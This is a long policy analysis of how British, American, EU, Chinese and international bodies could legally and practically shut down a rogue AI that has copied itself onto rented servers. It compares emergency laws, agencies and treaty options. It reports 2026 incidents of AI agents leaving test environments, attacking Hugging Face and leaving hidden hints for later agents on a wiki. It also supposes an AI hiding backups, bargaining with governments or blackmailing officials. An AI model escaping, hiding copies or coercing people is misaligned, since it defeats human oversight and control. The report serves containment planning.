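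The National Crime Agency (NCA) investigates serious and organised crime, and its National Cyber Crime Unit can arrest people, search buildings and seize equipment. In February 2024 the NCA led an international operation against LockBit, a criminal group that locked companies' files and demanded payment. Its officers secretly got into the group's systems and took control of its website, while police in several countries took down 34 servers. The group had a new website running within a week, and a rogue AI with hidden backups might return even sooner.

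The National Cyber Force, which GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence have run jointly since 2020, carries out Britain's offensive hacking. It disrupts the networks of hostile states, terrorists and criminals. Its published doctrine emphasises making opponents lose confidence in their information and technology. It is hard to know whether this would work on an AI. The force's ability to break into a server and disable what is running there seems more relevant.

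### One copy in Slough and another abroad

Suppose a copy of an American company's model is running in Slough, a town west of London with many data centres. The NCSC could respond most quickly by phoning the operator and explaining the danger. A responsible operator would probably isolate the machine within hours. The institute could then help check that the right model had stopped, and NCA investigators could copy the machine's memory and trace the payments.

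If the operator refused, the NCA could apply for a warrant to search the building and seize the server. A judge or magistrate would normally need grounds to believe that someone had committed a crime. The main hacking offences in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 depend on what a person knew or intended, so the NCA would have the same difficulty as the FBI once it became clear that no human was responsible. It might also struggle to freeze the AI's money if the AI had earned it honestly. The National Cyber Force would have almost nothing to do, because someone could unplug the machine.

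If a copy were running abroad, the NCA would have to ask the local police to act, as it did with LockBit. The NCSC could warn its foreign counterparts and tell them what to look for. If the local authorities would not help, the National Cyber Force could try to disable the copy itself. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 lets a secretary of state authorise acts overseas that would otherwise break British law, so the force would not need a criminal suspect. But it would face the same practical problems as US Cyber Command in getting into a foreign network. The institute could contribute only its knowledge of the model.

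### Who takes charge in a British crisis

In Britain, the department that normally deals with a subject also leads in a crisis, so the health department leads on an epidemic and the environment department on floods. The lead government department coordinates the others without taking over their powers. In a cyberattack, much of the work falls to the department whose services have failed. After hackers apparently using AI tools forced some of the Department for Work and Pensions' services offline in November 2026, Burnham asked that department to lead a review of the lessons. He also ordered an urgent investigation of the cause and a check of every department's defences.

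The department that would lead on a rogue AI is harder to identify. The Cabinet Office is responsible for the institute and AI strategy, while cyber security policy now belongs to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to SC Magazine UK. The Home Office is responsible for the NCA. The foreign secretary oversees GCHQ and shares responsibility for the National Cyber Force with the defence secretary. An AI in a single data centre could therefore concern five ministers, or six, including the health secretary, if it interfered with hospitals.

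In a serious emergency, ministers and officials meet as a committee called COBR, or "Cobra", after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms. The prime minister or another senior minister chairs it and invites whoever is needed, including police officers and scientists. The committee can meet within hours, and it would be a good place to settle a dispute over who should act. But it has no legal powers of its own, so each minister still has to rely on powers they have under existing law. Burnham has also created an AI Cabinet Committee, which he chairs. Its announced purpose is to make policy on the opportunities and risks of AI, which is different from running an emergency.

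### Could ministers use emergency regulations?

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make temporary laws in an emergency. The King makes them on ministers' advice, or a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. The Act sets three main tests:

- An emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen.
- The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or reduce some part of it.
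- The need is urgent.

Ministers must also have reason to think that existing laws would be too slow or not effective enough, and the regulations must be proportionate to the danger.

The Act's definition of an emergency covers war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. A rogue AI that nobody was directing would probably be neither. The definition also includes events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, for instance by killing people or by disrupting communications, health services or the supply of money, food or energy. An AI that was crippling hospitals would clearly qualify, but one that was quietly renting servers and copying itself might not, even though it would be much easier to stop at that stage. Ministers could argue that serious damage was about to happen, but they would need evidence about the AI's abilities and intentions, and the institute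 would be the obvious place to get it.

If the tests were met, the regulations could do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including requisitioning or destroying property. Ministers could order data centres to stop particular machines and cloud providers to close accounts, or send officials to take over a building. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. Neither limit would hinder a quick shutdown, but a hunt for hidden copies that lasted more than 30 days would need new regulations.

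The penalties are weak, since the regulations cannot create an offence that carries more than three months in prison and the fines would do little to deter a large company. No government is known to have used these powers, even during the coronavirus pandemic, when ministers relied on public health law and a new Act instead. Officials would have no precedent to work from and might have to draft the regulations overnight. They could save much of that time by drafting regulations for a rogue AI now.

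An older law, the Communications Act 2003, might allow quicker containment. It lets a secretary of state require Ofcom, the communications regulator, to have a network or service suspended to protect public safety or national security. That could cut a data centre's external connections, but the AI would still be running inside, along with anything else there that could work offline.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

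The Bill would give ministers a more permanent power. It amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which set security rules for cloud providers and essential services such as energy and water. The minister Kanishka Narayan called them the UK's only cross-sector cyber-security regulations in a February 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The Bill extends them to data centres and to companies that manage other organisations' computers, and it requires operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

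As introduced in November 2025, the Bill covered data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if a company ran the site purely for itself. A server with eight AI chips uses roughly ten kilowatts, so a one-megawatt site could power about 100 such servers. Dozens of copies of a large model could run at a site just below the limit. But the Bill would cover most of the big commercial sites, where a rogue AI would find it easiest to rent computing power.

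The Bill covers the owners of the machines, whom the American kill switch proposals largely leave out, but it does not cover a developer merely for training a dangerous model.

Clause 43 would let the minister give directions to regulated companies for national security purposes, but it is uncertain whether these could include an order to shut down an AI. David Chadwick, a Liberal Democrat MP, proposed adding "a requirement to remove, disable or modify hardware, software or other facilities", according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026). If the clause's list of requirements only gives examples, a minister could order a shutdown without Chadwick's addition. The addition would still be useful, because it would give a data centre's lawyers less to dispute in an emergency.

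A rogue AI would probably be enough to trigger the power. A government amendment in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) describes directions as being for circumstances "involving a risk to national security interests". That wording does not require the risk to come from a hostile state or a criminal. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 53* (2026), another part of the Bill lets the minister direct the regulators, which could help if one was slow to enforce an order.

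On 19 October the government also tabled an amendment to the Bill to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen, with the details to follow in later regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Accounts of its plans differ widely. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described a new clause that would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Miller, in *Cyber security*, described only a way to gather information after an incident in which people had lost "oversight or control" of an AI agent.

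Miller's company monitors AI agents, so he has an interest in stricter rules. But he reports that when the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister replied that he might have to write to her. Whichever reading is right, the power is for gathering information. It would help officials understand an escape and perhaps prevent the next one, but it wouldn't let them stop an escape in progress.

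The Bill was still not law on 30 November, though MPs had debated it again that month and Burnham's government promised to pass it. The government was also planning another amendment, which would commit it to review whether the rules should cover government services. As drafted, the Bill would require hospitals to meet the new standards but might not cover the benefits system that went offline in November.

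### Calls for a British kill switch

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to add an explicit shutdown power to the Bill. His amendment would have provided "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during an AI security or operational emergency, according to *Alex Sobel's amendment* by ControlAI, a campaign group that worked with him on the proposal. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the target as AI that poses a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports that more than ten MPs from several parties support the amendment.

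Sobel's clause was useful because it did not require a human culprit and would have let the minister stop one AI system without closing a whole data centre. However, it only allowed ministers to make regulations giving a secretary of state this power, so a government that disliked the idea could have chosen not to make them. It also covered only data centres, leaving out hacked office computers and the payment companies that keep a rogue AI supplied with servers.

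The clause did not become part of the Bill. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar measure in the Lords, calling it a "vital safety net", as ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reported. The government rejected it, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same model was available or developed elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which reposts a BBC report.

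The possibility of copies abroad is a good reason to doubt that Britain could protect itself from a foreign superintelligence by switching off its own computers, but a much weaker reason not to prepare for a copy running in Slough. Only British authorities can lawfully have that machine switched off, and other countries hunting for copies would expect them to do it. If every government refused to prepare because copies might exist elsewhere, nobody would shut any of them down.

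Others have asked for preparation short of a kill switch. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, urged the government to build a central capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to AI incidents. Lord Birt has proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience with a wide remit, but the government also rejected that idea, according to Mondaq.

The government's tone changed in October 2026. Narayan, by then the AI minister, promised to "use every power at our disposal" and to legislate wherever necessary. He told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. But *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far its rules should go. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, complained that the October plans contained "no new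 regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The clause on AI incidents came a week later and partly answers her first point. Her last point still holds, because any incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services, not to AI companies.

### What the institute would need in order to lead

Parliament would first have to establish the institute in law and give it the right to demand information from developers and inspect their systems, including models they use only internally. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British inspectors could reach at least one leading developer's staff within an hour. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, but Britain could make their cooperation a condition of selling AI in the country, though they might leave the British market instead.

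The institute would also need a way to get an order issued quickly. The simplest way would be to amend clause 43 so that it clearly covers disabling software, and to let a senior official at the institute issue a first order that lapses after a day or two unless a minister confirms it. The official could then act at night without waiting for a minister, and an elected politician would still be responsible for any longer order. The order would have to bind cloud providers and data centres as well as developers.

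The institute would also need enough staff to run a desk around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one post filled takes about five people, and a desk with three posts would take 15. The institute could pay for them out of its new money. But building its own forensic laboratory or hacking team would be wasteful when the NCA and the National Cyber Force already have them. It would do better to agree with those agencies in advance who does what, and to practise with them.

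The usual argument against this is that the institute would lose developers' cooperation if it took on enforcement. Companies currently let its researchers see unreleased models and discuss the models' weaknesses because the researchers cannot punish the companies. If they could shut a product down, company lawyers would probably want to review every conversation, and companies might withdraw some access. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

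The NCSC shows why the worry is reasonable. It is not a regulator, and under a 2023 agreement it asks victims before giving the data protection authority anything they said in confidence. Organisations under attack are more willing to call for help when the call will not lead to a fine. An institute that depended on early warnings from developers would benefit from the same trust.

But goodwill has not given the institute secure access either. It seems to have lost its early access to American models for a time, even though it has no enforcement powers. Banks and nuclear power stations deal constantly with inspectors who can penalise them, because the law requires it. A developer that knew it had to report an escape might also ask for help sooner.

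Parliament could limit the damage by separating testing from enforcement. Researchers would go on testing models under confidential agreements, while a separate duty team handled emergencies and the minister took responsibility for lasting orders and penalties. Some developers would still become more guarded, because they would know that a bad test result could reach the minister. That seems acceptable if the institute can legally demand the most important information. Without that right, giving the institute enforcement powers could leave it knowing less about the models it was supposed to stop.

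## What happens when the AI runs in another country?

A government can order a company to stop a server only if the company has something within its borders, such as an office, staff or money. It can pass laws about what happens abroad, but its police cannot enforce them on another state's territory without that state's consent. If a rogue AI has copies in Ohio, Frankfurt and Shenzhen, three governments each control part of the response, and a delay by any one of them could let the AI spread again.

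The location of a machine matters less than who controls it. The largest American cloud companies run data centres in dozens of countries, and their engineers can usually stop a machine in Frankfurt from Seattle. In China, local partners operate Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, so an order to Microsoft or Amazon might have no effect there. Investigators therefore need to find out early which company can log in to the machine and where that company has employees.

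### The lawful routes, from fastest to slowest

Officials can ask the cloud provider to suspend the account running the AI. The provider can do this if the account has broken its terms of service, without waiting for a court in either country. If the provider has staff in the country making the request, officials can show them the evidence in person. There seem to be no published figures on how long a suspension takes, but it could plausibly happen within hours if the provider is convinced.

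Compelling a provider is harder. In December 2013 a US court issued a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and the case lasted until April 2018, just after Congress passed the CLOUD Act. The act lets American authorities with a warrant demand data that a provider controls, wherever it is stored. EU rules that were due to apply from August 2026 give providers ten days to answer a similar order from another member state, or eight hours in an emergency. These laws would help investigators learn who had rented a server and where it had sent files, but they cover disclosing data and do not require a provider to switch anything off.

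**Police contact points.** The Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty with about 80 member countries, requires each member to keep a contact point open at all hours. An American duty officer could call a Japanese counterpart at night and ask Japan to preserve the records of a server in Osaka. The treaty guarantees preservation for at least 60 days. The Japanese police might also phone the data centre and persuade it to isolate the machine, but the treaty does not oblige them to.

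The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime concerns criminal investigations, and its hacking offences require intent, so a country could doubt that it applies to an AI that nobody is directing. Russia and China have not joined it. Both have signed a newer UN convention with a similar contact network, but that convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

Neither Europol nor Interpol can arrest anyone or seize a server. Europol, the EU's police agency, is good at getting several national forces to act at the same time, which a response to a rogue AI would need. In January 2021 it helped police in eight countries take over the servers of the Emotet botnet. But that operation took long preparation, as German police had been investigating Emotet since August 2018.

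Interpol has 196 members, including Russia and China, and a secure messaging system that runs day and night. It could get a warning to nearly every police force in the world within hours. Each force would then decide for itself what to do. Interpol's constitution also bars it from political and military matters, a rule that a government could cite if it suspected that the "rogue" AI was another country's weapon.

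**Formal legal assistance** starts when a prosecutor sends a request through the justice ministry to its foreign counterpart, which passes it to local prosecutors or a court. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests. The Budapest Convention's committee reported in 2014 that six to 24 months was normal. Officials can speed up an urgent case, but this route is mainly useful for obtaining evidence that is admissible at trial.

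All these arrangements exist mainly to collect evidence about crimes, so a foreign government that wants a copy of the AI stopped quickly usually depends on the goodwill of the provider or the local police. It could improve its chances by agreeing beforehand on what evidence its partners would accept, so that nobody has to explain what a rogue AI is during an emergency.

### What the European Union can order

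The EU has given a public body more power over the developers of AI models than the United States or Britain has. Its AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission's AI Office does most of the enforcement work.

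The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US Senate bill on testing by the Energy Department. Providers of these models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The law gives no number of days, but the code of practice in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* does:

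| What the model led to | Time for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, so under the code its first report would have been due on 25 July, 12 days after the agents' last activity there. The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, while Meta has not, according to Soares. Companies that have not signed must still obey the law, but can argue about what "undue delay" means.

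The Commission can also ask a provider to change or withdraw a model. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* sets out three kinds of request:

- measures to bring the provider into line with its legal obligations
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

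The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. A company that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent situations before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the law, which means the evidence looks sufficient unless somebody rebuts it.

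The same regulation could make the Commission a capable inspector. When it evaluates a model, it can demand up to the same access to the weights, and to the computers that host them, as the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider stop logging what the Commission's inspectors do. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute can only ask for such access. The Commission could use these powers to check whether a company had stopped every version of a model, provided it had already decided to evaluate that model.

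These powers apply to developers and the EU market, so they would do little to stop a copy that had escaped. The company could withdraw its model from every European customer while the copy kept running on a rented server in Frankfurt. The hosting provider or the German authorities would have to shut down that server.

### Could the AI Office act within hours?

The Commission probably could not act in time, although the law would not be the main obstacle. The regulation sets no waiting period for interim measures, and the 21 days that companies get to answer the Commission's findings apply to proceedings that may end in a fine. In principle, the Commission could issue an order on the day it learned of an escape. But it might not learn of the escape until five days after the developer did. It would also need evidence that the developer had broken the law, and a careful developer can have an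 accident without breaking any rule.

So far, the EU's regulator has investigated incidents after they happened. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their summer incidents before announcing them, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office issued its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. That was 27 days after it gained the power to do so and just over seven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face began. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. The office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests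 to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

Whether the AI Act covers those incidents is also disputed. The act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. The American kill switch bill has nearly the same gap. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that legal specialists think the act does not apply to the incidents, while a Commission official argued that it can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

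A German case shows how much the office depends on others to notice trouble. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a collaborative website for software developers, to store results and leave hints for later agents. Some also tried to exploit the site's security flaws. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when it arrived, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). The edits were on public pages for seven weeks, so a government team looking for such traces could have found them without any report.

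The AI Office is also limited by its staffing. 72news.ru's *Евросоюз ужесточил контроль за безопасностью искусственного интеллекта*, a Russian summary of a Politico article, reports that the unit that evaluates leading models has 36 employees. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the office was gaining 38 people, and it is unclear whether the two figures overlap. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. The office is not known to keep anyone on duty at night.

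In the first hours, the Commission's best option would be to phone the companies involved. A developer would probably take the call seriously because the Commission can shut it out of a very large market, and officials already know whom to call at OpenAI and Anthropic. They would have less influence over a small cloud company that had never heard of the AI Office.

### What China could do

China's published arrangements give the authorities broad powers in an emergency but do not appear to assign a rogue AI to any particular body. As Zhang and colleagues describe, the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as something officials should watch for. An official framework on AI safety names loss of control among the risks. Several organisations would have a part in the response:

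- The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates public AI services, and under a 2017 plan it coordinates the response to serious cyber incidents.
- CNCERT, the national computer emergency team, issues warnings and helps deal with attacks.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises telecoms companies and runs a national database of software flaws.
- The police investigate cybercrime.

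The official guidelines on emergencies at generative AI services, issued in September 2025, sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, but they are non-binding and addressed to the companies that run the services. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophes. They suggest adding measures for a real escape, such as having computing providers monitor their machines for signs that an AI is copying itself and cut off its access to hardware if they find any.

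The authorities could order a shutdown without AI-specific rules. The 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a serious violation. The Cybersecurity Law allows temporary restrictions on communications in a particular area, with the State Council's approval, to deal with a major security incident. The Emergency Response Law lets governments close premises and forbid the use of equipment during a disaster. Together, these powers would probably cover a data centre, its network connections and the company that runs it, even if nobody had committed a crime.

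Officials should also hear about incidents quickly. Rules in force since November 2025 give network operators four hours to report a fairly serious cyber incident, and operators of critical infrastructure one hour. These limits are much shorter than those in the EU code or the American kill switch bill. It is hard to know how well companies comply, and an operator must first notice that something is wrong.

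In early 2026, the spread of OpenClaw, an AI agent whose code anyone can use, tested China's regulators on a small scale. After Chinese companies and local governments adopted it widely, central regulators restricted its use in government offices and state-owned enterprises. CNCERT, China's computer emergency response team, warned that the agent might misunderstand its users and delete their emails. A state-backed industry body told organisations to monitor such agents in real time and shut down any risk as soon as they found it. The response was quick, but it dealt with a popular product, so it is little evidence of whether regulators could find a program that hides. The restrictions also covered only organisations that the government already controls.

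On paper, the Chinese government could probably stop a copy in Shenzhen faster than the US government could stop one in Virginia, but a foreign government couldn't force it to. Chinese officials might prefer to keep an escaped American model running in isolation and study it, and US officials might do the same with a Chinese one.

### The US–China incident channel

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The two governments describe the channel in almost the same words, but the White House calls it "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while China's State Council refers to "AI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

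Neither text defines an incident. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify what information each side would share. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the channel would cover incidents involving each country's own models and was still in development on 12 November.

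The next round of talks was due in November, probably around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. It is unclear whether the talks took place, and no incident is publicly known to have gone through the channel.

Specialists interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagree somewhat about what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would be much more useful for containment, because it could bring a warning while only a few copies of the AI existed. But it would also produce many more warnings, some of which would reveal embarrassing weaknesses at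 American or Chinese companies.

Triolo also points out that each government would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. China has general rules for cyber incidents, but the United States has no federal reporting law for AI developers. The US government might therefore not know that an American model had escaped, and so be unable to warn China.

Even a late warning could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If Washington had already told Chinese officials that an American model had escaped, they would be less likely to assume an attack when they found it inside a power company's computers. All four groups in RAND's exercise wanted a channel for such warnings, but one doubted that ordinary telephone and internet links would be safe, and neither government has said how it would secure the channel. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that news of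 an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. The leaders would need a way to confirm that they were talking to each other and not to the AI.

The channel's announced purpose is communication. Neither government has promised to shut down a copy of the AI on its territory when the other asks, or to let foreign specialists verify the shutdown. Such a promise would be more useful than a wider definition of "incident", but the two rivals may need some experience of exchanging warnings before either would make it.

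### The network of AI institutes

Governments with AI institutes or similar offices work together through a network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members compare ways of testing models and run joint tests, for instance to see whether an AI agent behaves as safely in other languages as in English. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and now describes its subject as AI measurement, evaluation and science.

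The network has no emergency role. Most of its members cannot give orders in their own countries, let alone to one another, and China was not a founding member. But the members' staff know each other and use similar methods, which could save time when several countries are trying to identify the same model on different servers. Triolo suggests that existing AI safety institutions could host the technical staff for the US–China channel. Somani and colleagues also want the institutes, developers and government departments to coordinate better across borders. The easiest improvement would be a list of people in each institute who can take a call at night, and of the police officers or regulators they would call next.

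### An international agency with shutdown powers

The case for an international agency is stronger if a rogue AI can negotiate than if it can merely spread. It might offer a government military secrets or a lead in medicine in exchange for a protected data centre, or threaten to release that government's own secrets. If every country decides separately, the AI needs only one to accept, and each may fear that a rival will accept first. An agency with the right to shut down a rogue AI in any member country would, in theory, take that decision away from governments before the AI made them an offer.

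Most specific proposals would not give an international body the power to shut down an AI. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most advanced AI projects, require audits and restrict how widely companies released their systems. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke favourably of a similar idea the following month. Maas and Villalobos reviewed proposals in 2023 and distinguished seven kinds of international AI institution, one of them for stabilisation and emergency response.

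The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation, wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In 2025, two of its researchers, Barnett and Scher, argued for building an "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. A draft treaty from the institute later that year would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the training of new models and moves AI chips into monitored facilities. If inspectors knew where nearly all the chips were, they could find a large rogue model much more easily. They could still miss a small model running on ordinary computers.

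The nuclear comparison offers limited encouragement, because the IAEA can inspect a country's nuclear material and report violations to the UN Security Council but cannot shut down a reactor. The Soviet Union admitted the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 only after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. Within five months, governments agreed on a treaty that required them to warn their neighbours early about such accidents, but each government kept the power to decide whether to shut down its own reactors.

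Governments have even more reason to refuse international inspections and shutdown orders when they concern AI. The data centre that hosts a rogue copy may also run a country's banking systems or military planning, and inspectors who can examine model weights could steal them. A shutdown over a false alarm could cost a company billions while its foreign competitors kept operating. The permanent members of the Security Council could also veto any attempt to punish them for refusing.

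The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have shown little interest in international powers to shut down AI. In September 2025 a White House official told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected centralised international control of AI. Before this year's summit Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. China had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025, but its announced aims were shared development and common rules. They did not mention shutting down systems in member states. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the limit of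 what US-China relations allow.

An agency would also be an attractive target for the AI, which would have to corrupt only one office instead of dozens. A system able to blackmail a minister could presumably blackmail an agency's director too. Requiring officials from several countries to approve each order would reduce this risk but slow the agency down.

A narrower treaty seems more achievable. Each country would promise to shut down any copies of a rogue AI on its territory within a fixed time after another member supplied evidence of an agreed kind, and to let a few foreign specialists verify the result. A small international office could keep the contact lists, run drills and pass on warnings, but it would not order shutdowns. The treaty would also need a penalty for sheltering a rogue AI, such as cutting off a country's supply of AI chips. Otherwise, a government tempted by an offer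 from the AI would lose little by breaking its promise.

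## Should one agency hold the whole job?

No existing agency could do the whole job. Giving one agency every power the job requires would combine a police force, a regulator and a military hacking unit. A civilian lead agency would probably work better, if it could order a first shutdown alone and had agreed in advance what its partners would do. It would still need limits, because its power to switch off a major AI service within an hour could be used by mistake or out of malice.

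### How the candidates compare

The ratings in this table are judgements, and a reader who knows one of the bodies well might change some of them by one level. "Good" means the body could do this part of the job now. "Partial" means it could do some of it, or only under certain conditions. "Poor" means it would depend on someone else to do it. The last row assumes that Congress creates the Department of Artificial Intelligence that Sanders and Casar propose.

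| Body | Legal power | Technical skill | Access to companies | Speed | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Poor: binds only civilian federal agencies | Partial: knows hacked networks better than AI models | Partial: knows infrastructure operators, cannot demand developers' logs | Partial: has a night desk but has lost a third of its staff | Poor: can only warn foreign counterparts |
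| FBI | Partial: has warrants, which usually need a suspected crime | Partial: strong forensics, little known expertise in models | Good: can compel records where most developers are based | Partial: warrants in hours, clean-ups in months | Partial: relies on foreign police |
| DC3 | Poor: supports other investigators | Partial: recovers data and traces payments | Partial: hears from defence contractors | Poor: waits for another body to ask | Partial: has a few foreign partnerships |
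| Cyber Command | Partial: broad abroad, very narrow at home | Partial: skilled hackers, new to escaped models | Poor: no right to see logs | Partial: always staffed, but breaking in can take months | Good: can disable servers without local help |
| NSA | Partial: can order only classified systems disconnected | Good: has hackers and an AI security centre | Partial: sees some models before release | Partial: fast only where it already has access | Good: watches foreign networks |
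| CAISI | Poor: relies on voluntary agreements | Good: tests leading models, with about 30 staff | Partial: depends on developers' consent | Poor: no known night desk | Poor: has research contacts only |
| UK AI Security Institute | Poor: cannot give orders | Good: has over 100 technical staff | Partial: depends on developers' consent | Poor: no known night desk | Poor: has research contacts only |
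| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Poor: advises victims | Partial: needs the institute's knowledge of models | Partial: operators trust it, but it cannot demand logs | Good: handles serious attacks routinely | Partial: can share GCHQ's intelligence |
| UK National Crime Agency | Partial: has warrants, which usually need a suspected crime | Partial: strong on cybercrime | Partial: most developers are abroad | Partial: needs a court | Partial: has led joint operations |
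| UK National Cyber Force | Partial: acts overseas when a minister approves | Partial: skilled hackers, unknown experience with models | Poor: no right to see logs | Partial: fast only where it already has access | Good: can disable foreign servers |
| New US department | Good: could order systems disconnected | Partial: would have to hire its experts | Good: would monitor development throughout | Poor: would take years to build | Poor: would start without partners |

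Only the department that doesn't exist yet gets a good mark for legal power, and none of the ten existing bodies has more than two good marks. Adding up the marks would be misleading, though, because some weaknesses are much easier to fix than others. Congress or Parliament could pass a single law giving an agency the power to order a shutdown, and a night desk needs few people. An agency needs years to learn how AI models behave, and probably longer to earn the trust of foreign police. So if lawmakers are willing to act, a poor mark for legal power should count less against a candidate than a poor mark for skill.

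### Three designs

Suppose a developer's staff report at 1 a.m. that a model has copied itself to rented servers, some in Virginia and the rest in a country whose government will not help. The next table shows what would happen if the United States had given all the powers to one agency, named a lead agency with partners, or created a new AI department.

| | One agency with all powers | Lead agency with named partners | New AI department |
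|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Its duty officer decides. The developer and cloud provider carry out the order. | The lead agency's duty officer decides, with a model specialist on the phone. The developer and cloud provider carry out the order. | Its duty officer decides. The developer carries out the order, and the cloud provider does if the law covers it. |
| First day | The agency's head extends the order. Its own agents seize the machines in Virginia, and its own hackers attack the foreign copies once the president approves. | The lead agency's head and a second official extend the order. The FBI seizes the machines, and Cyber Command attacks the foreign copies once it has approval. | The department's secretary extends the order. The FBI and Cyber Command decide for themselves whether to act on the department's evidence. |
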